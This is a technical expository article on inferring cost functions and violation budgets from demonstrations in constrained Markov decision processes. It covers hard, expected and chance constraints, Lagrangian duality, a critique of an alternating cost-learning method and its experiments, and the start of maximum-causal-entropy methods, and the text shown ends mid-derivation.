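# Inferring soft constraints and violation budgets from demonstrations

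## Costs, budgets and the problem of inferring them

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a demonstrator performs a task many times and an algorithm looks for the restrictions under which the recorded behaviour would make sense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway. The right gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather, so the rule is hard to write down in advance, but drivers who merge well can still demonstrate it.

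Most early work in the field looked for rules that the demonstrator never breaks. Plenty of real limits are looser than that. A courier firm may want its vans to stay under a certain fuel use on average and not mind one bad Tuesday. Recovering a limit of this sort means recovering a cost function, which gives the cost of each action in each situation, and a budget, the largest expected total cost that the demonstrator tolerates. A limit on expected cost is a soft constraint, because single runs may exceed it. (Some papers use the same phrase for a penalty subtracted from the reward, which is a different thing.)

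### Decision processes with a budget

The standard model of a task that unfolds in steps is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It collects a reward r(s, a), and the next state follows at random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a random starting state produces a trajectory τ, the whole sequence of states and actions, with cumulative reward

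R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent without constraints looks for the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward, E[R(τ)].

*Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) illustrates the model with a delivery truck. From its warehouse, the truck can serve company A, B or C for a reward of 5, 3 or 1, and then pays 1 in fuel to reach a second warehouse. The best plan is A, for a total of 4. If the truck weighs 300, 200 or 100 kg on the three trips and must stay within 200 kg, it can't serve A, and B becomes the best plan with a total of 2.

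A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) builds such limits into the model. Each action in each state now also has a cost c(s, a), the costs add up along a trajectory to a cumulative cost C(τ) with the same discounting, and the agent's problem becomes

maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ β

where β is the budget. The expectation in the constraint matters a good deal. If the truck only had to *average* 200 kg, it could serve A on half its trips and C on the other half, for the same average total of 2. Someone watching would then see it overloaded every other day.

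### Hard, expected and chance constraints

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) explains the difference with an instruction to use no more than three units of energy. Applied to trips, the instruction has at least three readings. As a hard constraint, it means that C(τ) ≤ 3 on every trip. As an expected constraint, the kind used in a CMDP, it means that E[C(τ)] ≤ 3. As a chance constraint, it means that a trip stays within three units with probability at least δ, or P(C(τ) ≤ 3) ≥ δ. The table applies the three readings to invented trip records, with δ set at 0.9.

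| Energy used | Hard | Expected | Chance (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trips: 2, 3.5 and 3.5 | Broken | Met (average 3) | Broken (one trip in three within the limit) |
| Ten trips: nine of 0, one of 30 | Broken | Met (average 3) | Met |
| Ten trips: nine of 3, one of 300 | Broken | Broken (average 32.7) | Met |

An expected constraint limits the average cost across trips, so the size of each overshoot matters, but trips with low costs can offset it. A chance constraint restricts how often trips exceed the limit, regardless of how far they exceed it. Satisfying one of these constraints doesn't guarantee satisfying the other at the same limit.

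Hard constraints are a special case of both. If costs are never negative and the budget β is 0, every trajectory the policy can produce must cost exactly zero, because any chance of a positive cost would raise the expected cumulative cost above zero. With a cost of 1 for each forbidden action in each forbidden state and 0 for everything else, the budget becomes a list of prohibitions. The argument fails if some costs are negative, because a negative cost on one trajectory could then offset a violation on another.

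More generally, Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard when the budget equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, and soft when the budget is higher. A hard limit of three units per trip is a little more awkward to express. Setting β = 3 in the CMDP does not produce it, but Gaurav shows that a chance constraint with δ = 1 does. Another way is to include the running total in the state and assign a cost only once the total exceeds three.

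One reason to model a demonstrator as accepting violations is that they may be unavoidable. Gaurav and colleagues point out that where outcomes are partly random, an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero, so a strict constraint may rule out every policy. They also mention noisy sensors and lapses in the demonstrations. A positive budget can allow for all of these, and it even permits some very high-cost actions if they are rare enough.

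### Occupancy measures and the penalty weight

Searching directly over policies is messy, because an action taken now changes which states come later. CMDP theory gets around this with the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected cumulative reward is then the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and expected cumulative cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) c(s, a). Both are linear in ρ.

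Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The visits have to balance. For each state s, with μ(s) the probability of starting there and P(s | s′, a′) the probability of moving there from s′ after action a′,

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. In words, the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. These balance conditions are linear as well, and so the whole CMDP turns into a linear programme: choose ρ ≥ 0 to maximise Σ ρr, subject to Σ ρc ≤ β and the balance conditions. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give a recent statement of it, with constraints that set minimums, which a change of sign turns into budgets. Dividing recovers the policy: π(a | s) is ρ(s,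 a) over the total for state s. In states that the policy never visits the total is zero and any choice will do, which is a first hint that demonstrations leave some things open.

Many authors multiply ρ by 1 − γ so that it sums to one, which shrinks the budget by the same factor. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 3 becomes 0.03, so budgets from different papers may not be directly comparable.

The occupancy measure also loses information. Suppose one commuter tosses a weighted coin each morning and takes a tolled road with probability 0.3, while another tosses the same coin once on Monday and keeps to the result until Friday. Leaving discounting aside, both average 1.5 tolls a week and have the same occupancy measure, but the second commuter always pays either five tolls or none. Both therefore satisfy the same constraints on expected cost, but a chance constraint on the weekly total can permit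 one and rule out the other.

The budget has a price attached. Take the CMDP and, in place of the limit, charge the agent λ for each unit of expected cost above β and credit it λ for each unit below. This gives the Lagrangian:

E[R(τ)] − λ (E[C(τ)] − β)

Apart from the fixed term λβ, the Lagrangian is the expected cumulative value of r − λc, so for any given penalty weight λ the agent faces an unconstrained problem with an adjusted reward. Strong duality holds for any linear programme that has a solution, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes for this case. For some λ ≥ 0, therefore, the best value of the Lagrangian equals the best value of the original problem. That λ is the reward the agent would give up to avoid one more unit of cost. It is also, at the margin, the extra reward the agent could gain from one more unit of budget.

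Complementary slackness ties λ to the budget:

λ (β − E[C(τ)]) = 0

At least one factor must be zero. If the agent leaves some of its budget unspent, the budget is slack, a larger one would not help, and λ is zero. If λ is positive, the agent spends the whole budget. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a common way of finding λ, using an update that raises the multiplier while the agent misses its target and lowers it, but never below zero, while the agent has room to spare. If the agent always has room to spare, λ ends up at zero.

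A CMDP cannot always be solved as an ordinary decision process with the reward r − λc, even when λ is correct. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, as *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes. With a single cost, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most two deterministic ones. When two are needed, both of them and all their mixtures score equally well on r − λc. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that an agent that knows only the correct λ may therefore pick any of these policies, including ones that break the budget. In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and otherwise as much time as possible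 in the middle one. Tossing a fair coin at every step achieves this, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can guarantee that an agent learns to do it.

The best policy in a CMDP can depend on where trajectories tend to start, because the budget applies to the average cost over all of them, unlike in an ordinary decision process, where one policy is best from every starting point. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* works through an example with two states, left and right, in which only the immediate step counts. With costs shifted so that none is negative, moving from left to right has reward 1 and cost 2, staying on the left has reward 0 and cost 1, and being on the right has reward 1 and cost 0. The budget is 1. If 60% of trajectories start on the left, the best policy moves right from there two times in three, but if 80% do, it moves right only one time in four. An observer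 who looked only at choices made on the left might well conclude that the second agent was more cautious, even though both agents have the same costs and budget.

### A driver with two roads

For example, a driver chooses each day between a fast road, with reward 10 and cost 1, and a slow road, with reward 6 and cost 0. The cost might represent a risk to pedestrians on a street where through traffic is unwelcome. The budget is an expected cost of 0.3 per day. Each day is a single-step trajectory, so discounting has no effect.

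Let p be the probability of taking the fast road. Expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and expected cost is p. Reward rises with p, so the driver chooses the largest p the budget allows, p = 0.3, and earns 7.2 on average. The occupancy measure is 0.3 for the fast road and 0.7 for the slow one.

The Lagrangian is 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.3). The best choice is the fast road every day if λ is below 4 and the slow road every day if λ is above 4. At λ = 4 the two roads are equally good, since the fast road is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the slow one. This makes every value of p equally good, so the penalty weight explains why the driver is willing to mix roads, but the budget is needed to explain the 30%.

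λ is the extra reward the driver gains per unit of extra budget β. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 lets the driver take the fast road on 40% of days and increases the reward by 0.4 to 7.6, so λ is 4. With a budget of 2, the driver takes the fast road every day and uses only 1 unit of the budget, so the constraint is slack and λ is zero.

The kind of constraint affects the driver's behavior here too. A hard limit of 0.3 on each day's cost would keep the driver on the slow road every day, with a reward of 6. A chance constraint that the day's cost stay within 0.3 with probability at least 0.7 would produce the same 30% as the expected constraint.

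A standard algorithm can fail even on a problem this small. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reports a simulation of a nearly identical case, with one state, two actions and a threshold of one half. When the policy adapted quickly and the multiplier slowly, the policy kept swinging between the two pure choices and never settled on the mixture. Reversing the speeds fixed this. According to the post, almost every paper on learning in CMDPs that used two speeds had them the wrong way round as of 2020. The swinging matters for inference because many inverse methods have to solve a CMDP repeatedly.

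### Working backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older, related problem, starts from demonstrations by an unconstrained agent and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal. If the demonstrator has a budget, this method would tend to return the combined function r − λc instead of separating the reward r from the cost c. Liu and colleagues observe that extracting the cost requires λ, and that finding λ amounts to solving the constrained problem anyway.

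They also argue that the sum carries over badly to new settings. In their example, a demonstrator always takes a route worth 9, although a shorter one is worth 10. Either a ban on some spot along the shorter route or a penalty of 1.5 for passing through it would explain this. If the longer route is worth only 8 in a new setting, an agent that inferred the ban still takes it, while an agent that inferred the penalty takes the shorter route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. This is a good reason to care about the difference, but it favours constraints only if the demonstrator was obeying one. If the demonstrator was weighing a penalty, the ban gives the wrong prediction.

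Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually takes as input a set of demonstrated trajectories, the reward function r, and either the transition probabilities or a simulator in which the algorithm can try out policies. Very often the budget β is also an input. The main output is a cost function c such that an agent that solves the CMDP with r, c and β behaves like the demonstrator. Most algorithms alternate between solving the CMDP for the current guess at c and revising that guess. Some also estimate λ or β, or return a probability distribution over possible answers. Gaurav calls the problem "inverse constraint learning" when the reward is known and keeps "inverse constrained reinforcement learning" for learning the reward and constraints together, while Liu and colleagues use the second name when the reward is known.

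Gaurav and colleagues make the large assumption that the reward is known, because it is hard to tell whether an observed behaviour obeys a constraint, maximises a reward, or does both. In the two-road example, a driver who likes both roads equally and has no constraint might also take the fast one on 30% of days. Knowing the reward gap of 4 rules out indifference, so something must be holding the driver back. The assumption is still in use; *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), for example, takes the reward as known and leaves the user to set the cost threshold. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) is an exception. It groups unlabelled demonstrations by the preferences behind them, and learns separate reward weights for each group along with the hard constraints that all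 the demonstrators share. Because the constraints are hard, there is no budget to infer.

An error in the assumed reward causes an error in the inferred cost. If the driver values the fast road at 8 but the analyst assumes 10, the analyst will infer λ = 4 instead of the correct 2. The 30% does not change. This may be a minor worry for a robot whose task reward an engineer wrote, but it seems a serious one for people, because nobody has a record of their reward functions.

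Even with the right reward, the value of such an inference depends on two questions. The first is whether demonstrations can separate the budget from the scale of the cost. A driver who assigns the fast road a cost of 2 and tolerates 0.6 a day will also take it on 30% of days, and observing more days on the same two roads won't reveal the difference. The second is what happens when an analyst assumes a hard constraint but the demonstrator had a soft one. Current methods make this assumption. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) treats every state and action in the demonstrations as known to be safe. By that standard the fast road is safe, because the driver sometimes uses it, and the analyst has to find another reason why the driver takes the slow road on the other 70% of days.

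## Learning the cost function when the budget is fixed in advance

One way to make the inverse problem manageable is to choose the budget β by hand and learn only the cost function. Gaurav and colleagues did this in 2022, with what they believed to be the first method for learning soft constraints of the CMDP kind, and Gaurav revised the method in 2025. Scaling the cost function and the budget together leaves the constraint unchanged, so the cost function can adjust to whatever budget the analyst picks.

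The method alternates between a policy step and a cost step, much as inverse reinforcement learning often alternates between improving a policy and revising a reward. Write J_r(π) and J_c(π) for the expected cumulative reward and cost of a policy π, π_E for the demonstrator's policy, and Π for the set of policies found so far, which starts out empty. The policy step solves the CMDP for the current cost function and adds the answer to Π:

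maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ β

The cost step then looks for a new cost function:

maximise, over all cost functions c, the smallest J_c(π) among the policies in Π, subject to J_c(π_E) ≤ β

In other words, it chooses the cost function that makes the lowest cost among the policies found so far, Π, as high as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's average cost at or below the budget β. If that lowest cost is now above β, every policy in Π exceeds the budget, and the policy step has to find a new policy.

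For the driver with two roads, suppose the analyst knows the rewards of 10 and 6, sees the driver take the fast road on 30% of days, and supplies the correct budget of 0.3. All costs start at zero, so the policy step returns the fast road every day. The cost step raises the fast road's cost c_f as far as it can, subject to 0.3c_f + 0.7c_s ≤ 0.3, where c_s is the slow road's cost. If costs can't be negative, the best choice is c_f = 1 and c_s = 0. The policy step then returns the fast road on 30% of days, which matches the driver. The method also finds the true cost function here, but it isn't guaranteed to in general.

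### The convergence theorem

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the last policy the alternation adds to Π generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator's policy. They make three assumptions:

- Rewards are never negative.
- The number of possible policies is finite.
- No other policy has the same expected cumulative reward as the demonstrator's.

They argue that the first assumption loses no generality, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which policies are better. This is true if all trajectories have the same length, but if some end early, the constant favours the longer ones. They defend the second assumption on the grounds that computers store policy parameters with finite precision, which makes the number of policies finite. That number is still enormous, and the proof guarantees only that the algorithm will finish by the time it has tried every policy.

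The proof works by contradiction, and the main idea in it is a cost function proportional to the reward:

ĉ(s, a) = β r(s, a) / J_r(π_E)

Under ĉ, a policy's expected cost is its expected reward times β / J_r(π_E). The demonstrator's expected cost therefore equals β, so ĉ is an allowed choice in the cost step.

Suppose Π does not contain the demonstrator's policy, and take any policy in Π. The cost step always keeps the demonstrator within budget, so the demonstrator's policy was available each time the policy step ran. The policy step returned this one instead, so it must have earned at least as much as the demonstrator's. By the third assumption it earned strictly more, and so under ĉ it costs strictly more than β. The cost step can therefore push every policy in Π over the budget.

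Suppose the algorithm has converged. The last policy it found satisfies the budget under the final cost function, so the smallest cost in Π is at most β. This contradicts the previous paragraph unless the last policy is the demonstrator's.

The proof also needs three conditions that the theorem doesn't state. The budget must be positive, because with β = 0 the function ĉ is zero everywhere and excludes nothing. The demonstrator's expected reward must be positive, since the formula divides by it. The demonstrator must also be within budget under the starting cost function. These conditions are mild for a soft constraint, but the first means that the proof doesn't cover a hard constraint written as a budget of zero.

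### Matching behaviour without finding the true cost

The theorem concerns behaviour and does not show that the learned cost function resembles the true one. The proof itself gives an example where the two are far apart. For the driver, ĉ gives the fast road a cost of 0.42 and the slow road a cost of 0.25. With a budget of 0.3, an agent with these costs takes the fast road on 30% of days, as the driver does. But the learned constraint has nothing to do with pedestrians. It caps average earnings at 7.2 and penalises use of the slow road as well as the fast one. More generally, different cost functions can lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour alone may not identify the true one.

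The proof also doesn't rely on the demonstrator obeying a constraint. The method would find a cost function even for a driver who cares only about the reward but picks roads at random, and so takes the fast road on 30% of days. Gaurav and colleagues hypothesise that, given suboptimal demonstrations, their method would learn an alternative constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrator was following a constraint.

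Even after finding a cost function that reproduces the behaviour, the procedure can easily replace it with one that doesn't. Once Π contains the demonstrator's policy, the cost step can't achieve more than β, and in the driver example it can achieve this by assigning a cost of 0.3 to both roads. Every policy then has a cost of exactly 0.3, so the constraint excludes nothing, and the next policy step would choose the fast road every day. It makes sense to stop when the demonstrator's policy appears and keep the cost function that led to it. The published algorithm instead adjusts the cost function once more before checking whether to stop, although its modified cost step would avoid assigning 0.3 to both roads.

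*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about hard constraints. It considers an ideal learner whose demonstrator either chooses with some randomness or performs several tasks under one constraint. According to the summary in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, this learner recovers all the states from which failure is unavoidable, usually a larger set than the failures themselves. For a car that must not hit a wall, that set includes being a few metres from the wall at high speed. The set would be smaller for a car with better brakes, so the learned constraint depends partly on the car.

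### Policies that earn the same

Gaurav's thesis states the theorem without the assumption that the demonstrator's expected reward is unique. It says the proof uses three assumptions but lists only two. The proof then claims that if the last policy differs from the demonstrator's, its expected reward must also differ. That claim is the missing assumption, and the theorem is false without it.

In one example, two roads each have a reward of 10, the budget is 0.5, and the demonstrator takes each road on half of all days. With costs at zero, every policy earns 10, so the policy step may return the left road every day. The cost step then raises the left road's cost to 1 and leaves the right road's at 0, after which the policy step may return the right road every day. With both policies in Π, the cost step can do no better than a cost of 0.5 on each road, which puts every policy within budget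 again. The policy step can then keep returning policies it has already found. If it does, the last policy added to Π is the right road every day, and the demonstrator's half-and-half pattern never appears.

Without uniqueness, the argument shows only that some policy in Π gets as much reward as the demonstrator. The revised proof also assumes that the last policy gets no more reward than any earlier one. This may not hold, because the cost step picks a new cost function each time and can bring a higher-reward policy back within the budget.

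The assumption is quite restrictive. If the driver also has a third road with a reward of 8, then taking it on 60% of days and the slow road on the rest earns 7.2, the same as the demonstrator. The theorem then no longer applies, although the method may still succeed because it can put a very high cost on a road the driver never takes.

### The practical algorithm

Gaurav and colleagues do not run the procedure in this form. An analyst has recordings and not the demonstrator's policy, so they estimate J_c(π_E) by averaging the discounted cost over the recorded trajectories, of which there are 50 in each simulated task. They also replace the awkward max-min problem in the cost step. Instead of the cheapest policy in Π, the new version uses a weighted mixture π_mix of all of them:

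maximise J_c(π_mix) over all cost functions c, subject to J_c(π_E) ≤ β

With this change, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to converge to the demonstrator's behaviour, as the paper acknowledges, though it still converged in the reported experiments. The average expected cost over Π can rise while one policy's expected cost stays low. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and Π holds two policies with equal weight. A cost function that gives them expected costs of 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average, 0.5, than one that gives both 0.4. But the first function leaves the second policy within budget, so the policy step may return that policy again.

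The weights in the mixture are meant to help when some trajectories in Π look just like the demonstrator's. For these trajectories, the objective pushes up the same costs that the constraint holds down, which slows learning. To compute the weights, the algorithm first uses the states and actions in the demonstrations to train a normalising flow, a neural network that estimates how probable a data point is. It then computes the negative log-probability of each demonstrated step, and takes the mean and standard deviation of these values. A new step counts as unlike the demonstrator's if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the mean. A trajectory's weight is the fraction of its steps that are unlike the demonstrator's, and a policy's weight is the average weight of its trajectories. The algorithm samples from the policies in proportion to their weights, then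 weights each sampled trajectory again when it averages the costs.

With a perfect density estimate for the driver, the fast road has probability 0.3 and the slow road 0.7, so their negative log-probabilities are 1.20 and 0.36. The mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so the cut-off, their sum, is about 1.00. The fast road is above the cut-off and therefore counts as unlike the driver, even though the driver takes it three days in ten. This does no harm here, because it directs the cost step to the fast road. But the rule is slightly odd for a demonstrator who accepts some violations, since it treats the driver's own occasional violations as somebody else's behaviour.

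To enforce the constraint, the cost step uses a penalty method, which means that it minimises

−J_c(π_mix) + k · max(0, J_c(π_E) − β)

Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, k stays fixed throughout, and it has to be large enough for the penalty to limit the cost. If the mixture consists of fast-road trips, each unit added to the fast road's cost raises J_c(π_mix) by 1 but the driver's average cost by only 0.3, so k must be greater than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Gaurav and colleagues tried 1.5, 15 and 150, found 1.5 too weak, and used 15.

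The policy step instead alternates many times between two updates. The first adjusts the policy until the estimated cost is within budget. The second improves the reward with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and ignores the cost. Because the updates alternate, the policy meets the budget only approximately. Gaurav explains that adding a sizeable penalty to the reward update left the policy stuck at solutions that were within budget but otherwise poor. The experiments on the simulated robots and one of the driving tasks used a ready-made Lagrangian solver from OpenAI instead, because it was faster.

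The cost function is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Its last layer is a sigmoid, which keeps every output between 0 and 1, so the output is easy to read as a rating of how unsafe an action is. When the same network was trained directly on the true costs of the simulated tasks, its error was zero to two decimal places.

The rescaling argument for fixing the budget works only if the cost function can take arbitrary values, as the paper notes, but the sigmoid limits the network's output to at most 1. If the analyst gives the driver a budget of 2, the matching cost for the fast road is 6.7, which the network can't output. No policy can then exceed the budget, so the method predicts the fast road every day. In the practical version, the choice of budget β therefore affects what the method can learn, and raising it in two test tasks spread high costs over more of the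 map.

Each round trains a new policy from scratch under the current cost function. The experiments used ten rounds for the smallest tasks, five for the robots and three for one of the driving tasks, and average training times ranged from an hour and a quarter to nearly ten hours. The amount of computation remains a common complaint. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) object that repeated constrained reinforcement learning needs a lot of computation and data, and that exploring during training may break the constraint the learner is trying to find. The concern about exploration applies with some force here because the first policy may face no effective constraint, though violations in a simulator are harmless. Their alternative avoids this exploration by learning a model of the environment from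 the demonstrations, but it learns hard constraints, so it doesn't replace the method for demonstrators with budgets.

### Two error measures and the main results

Gaurav and colleagues score the method in two ways. One is constraint mean squared error, the average squared difference between the learned and true cost functions over an even grid of states and actions. If the true costs are all 0 or 1, a learned function that is off by 1 at 8% of the points and exactly right elsewhere has an error of 0.08. The measure can't be used for real drivers, because their true cost function is unknown. It can also be misleading when two cost functions differ only in scale. Gaurav points out that such functions can describe the same constraint, given matching budgets, even when the error between them is arbitrarily large.

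Normalised accrual dissimilarity compares how often the demonstrator and the learned policy visit each point on the grid, with both sets of counts scaled to sum to one. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the scaled counts, roughly the least amount of shifting needed to turn one pattern of visits into the other. The grids differ from task to task, so a score of 3 in one task and 1 in another is weak evidence of which match was closer. Because the measure uses only visit counts, it would not distinguish the commuter who tosses a coin daily from the one who tosses it weekly.

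The simulated tasks were two small gridworlds, two versions of CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), and two robots called Ant and HalfCheetah in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In the 2022 experiments, the cost error was between 0.02 and 0.08 on all six tasks. The thesis reprints these figures.

Those results are good for a method with no theoretical guarantee about the true cost, but the set-up helped. The true cost functions lay within the network's range of 0 to 1, and the demonstrations came from agents that the authors had trained to respect a budget, which the method then received as an input. The behaviour scores were less consistent. For HalfCheetah, the cost error was only 0.05, but the dissimilarity averaged 10.16 with a standard deviation of 7.49 over five runs. The authors suspect that the policy step failed to find the best policy for a cost function that was roughly correct.

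### What happens when parts of the method change

The paper also tests the method without the mixture and without the reweighting. When the cost step used only the latest policy, the method tended to diverge or cycle on the first gridworld. This fits the theorem, which requires the cost step to keep earlier policies over the budget as well as the latest one. Keeping the mixture but weighting all policies equally slowed convergence on the second gridworld and on one version of CartPole. On the other version of CartPole, every variant did about equally well. The paper describes the gain from reweighting as minor, so the mixture seems to be more important.

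They also tried a Lagrangian version of the cost step on the first gridworld, with a multiplier in place of the fixed number k. The multiplier oscillated. At first most demonstrations satisfied the learned constraint, but this share fell during training. The final cost function was noisy but still reasonable, so the approach isn't wrong in principle, but it has the same oscillation problem as multiplier methods for ordinary CMDPs.

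A third experiment made the first gridworld slippery. With a given slip probability, the agent moved in a random direction instead of the one it chose.

| Slip probability | Cost error | Behaviour dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.29 |

A small chance of slipping improved the learned cost function. Gaurav and colleagues explain that slips take the agent to more of the grid, so the method learns about places it would otherwise never have visited. At a slip probability of 0.5, the demonstrations were so noisy that this advantage disappeared. The match between learned and demonstrated behaviour got worse with each increase in slip probability. The method's ability to cope with moderate randomness is encouraging, but the experiment used only one 7-by-7 grid.

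### Where the budgets came from

A person set the budget in all of these experiments. Gaurav describes the budget, β, as a "fixed and given parameter". The table lists the values, including those for two tasks based on recordings of real traffic: keeping a distance from the car in front (HighD) and changing lanes (ExiD). The last column compares each budget with the largest possible discounted cost, which an agent would incur if every step cost 1 until the time limit.

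| Task | β in the thesis's main table | β in the 2022 settings | Share of largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gridworlds | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% |
| CartPole, keep to the right | 20 | 50 | 23% or 58% |
| CartPole, stay near the middle | 20 | 30 | 23% or 35% |
| Ant | 15 | 5 | 15% or 5% |
| HalfCheetah | 15 | 15 | 15% |
| HighD | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| ExiD | 5 | 5 | 5% |

The two columns list different budgets for CartPole and Ant. The thesis repeats the 2022 values in its appendix, and its error figures for these tasks are identical to the earlier ones, so the 2022 settings probably produced the results.

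Gaurav and colleagues chose a budget of 0.99 for the gridworlds to rule out any square with a cost of 1. This works only if every trajectory is the same. Otherwise, an agent could enter one forbidden square on 99 trips out of 100 and still meet the constraint. In CartPole, the cart may start in a high-cost area and needs time to leave it, so they allowed a large budget and picked between 30 and 50 by trying both. For the robots and ExiD, they tried 5 and 15. Someone working with real demonstrations could also try several budgets, but couldn't use the cost error to choose among them.

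The demonstrations for the simulated tasks were generated so that their average cost stayed within the same β later given to the method. The experiments therefore show how well the method learns a cost function when the budget is right. They do not test whether it could discover a budget or, for most of the tasks, how much a wrong budget would worsen the results. The highway recordings have no known budget, and the analysts chose the values 0.1 and 5.

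The supplied budget, β, also affects how costly the demonstrator's behavior appears. If costs have no upper limit, the cost step can always improve its objective by scaling them up until the demonstrator's average cost reaches β. The demonstrator will then seem to use the whole budget whether the analyst enters 0.3, 0.6 or 5, so this result would not be evidence about the demonstrator's behavior.

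*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also starts from a formulation with a user-set threshold and the same kind of policy step. Its cost step has no budget and searches only for the function that best separates the learner's cost from the demonstrator's.

The algorithm the paper then develops replaces the constrained policy step with a safety filter, which changes a controller's action only when the action would lead somewhere unsafe. This removes the budget on expected cost, but the user still has to choose the learned score above which a state counts as unsafe. The paper uses a cut-off of 0.3 for a pendulum, 0.4 for a simple car, and 0.6 for a point robot and a quadrotor. Because the cut-off applies to each state separately, it doesn't translate directly into the average cost that the demonstrator tolerates.

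## Maximum-causal-entropy methods: matching average cost or learning a penalty

The alternating method needs a budget from the analyst and assumes that the demonstrator has found the best policy within it. Real drivers do not always do so. A second family of methods assumes that the demonstrator favours better actions but chooses with some randomness. These methods either estimate the tolerated cost from the recordings or do not use a budget.

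Maximum-causal-entropy methods follow the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the most random policy consistent with the data, because a more predictable one would add assumptions that the data don't support. Entropy is the average of −log p over the possible outcomes. It is 0.69 for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands heads. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the model can treat a poor action as a random mistake, so every recorded trajectory has positive probability. This is useful for modeling demonstrators who sometimes break a rule, but a violation that the demonstrator's budget allowed looks the same as a mistake.

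### Why the entropy has to be causal

A trajectory contains random outcomes as well as random choices, so its entropy is the sum of two parts:

Σₜ γᵗ H(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) + Σₜ γᵗ H(aₜ | sₜ)

The first part measures how unpredictable the environment is, and the second how unpredictable the agent's choices are. An agent that maximised the total would gain from any action with an uncertain result. If it valued each unit of entropy at one unit of reward, an action that led to either of two places with equal probability would earn a bonus of 0.69 for the uncertainty alone. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and credits Ziebart with the remedy in 2010, which was to keep only the second part. That part is the causal entropy:

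H(π) = −E[Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Each term depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. In a deterministic environment, the first part is zero, so the distinction disappears.

A common simplification goes wrong for a similar reason. It makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(R(τ)) times the probabilities of the transitions along it. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an agent that can reach its goal by a long, safe path or by a shortcut that fails half the time. Suppose, with rewards slightly different from theirs, that the safe path earns 1, a successful shortcut 3 and a failed one −100. The formula gives these outcomes weights of e¹, ½e³ and ½e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the model predicts a successful shortcut 79% of the time. No policy can achieve more than 50%, but the formula treats the shortcut's outcome as something the agent can choose, with only a small penalty for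 improbability.

In constraint inference, this error could lead an analyst to infer a constraint that doesn't exist. The shortcut is worth −48.5 on average, so a sensible demonstrator would always take the safe path. An analyst using the wrong formula would expect the demonstrator to take the shortcut often, never see it happen, and conclude that something must forbid it.

### From entropy to a policy

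In this model, the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus η times the causal entropy, minus a penalty. A higher temperature η gives more weight to randomness. The penalty uses the weighted sum λ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of non-negative cost features that might record speeding or driving close to a pedestrian, and λ contains their weights.

Take a single choice first, in which action a has value Q(a). The agent chooses probabilities π(a) that sum to one and maximise

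Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − η Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must make no difference, so Q(a) − η log π(a) must be the same for every action. This means that π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/η). Dividing by the total gives

π(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/η), where V = η log Σₐ exp(Q(a)/η)

Substituting this policy back into the objective shows that V is also the highest value the agent can achieve, including the entropy term. V is a soft maximum that approaches the largest Q(a) as η approaches zero.

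For a task with many steps, the same argument applies at each state, with the future folded into the value of the current action:

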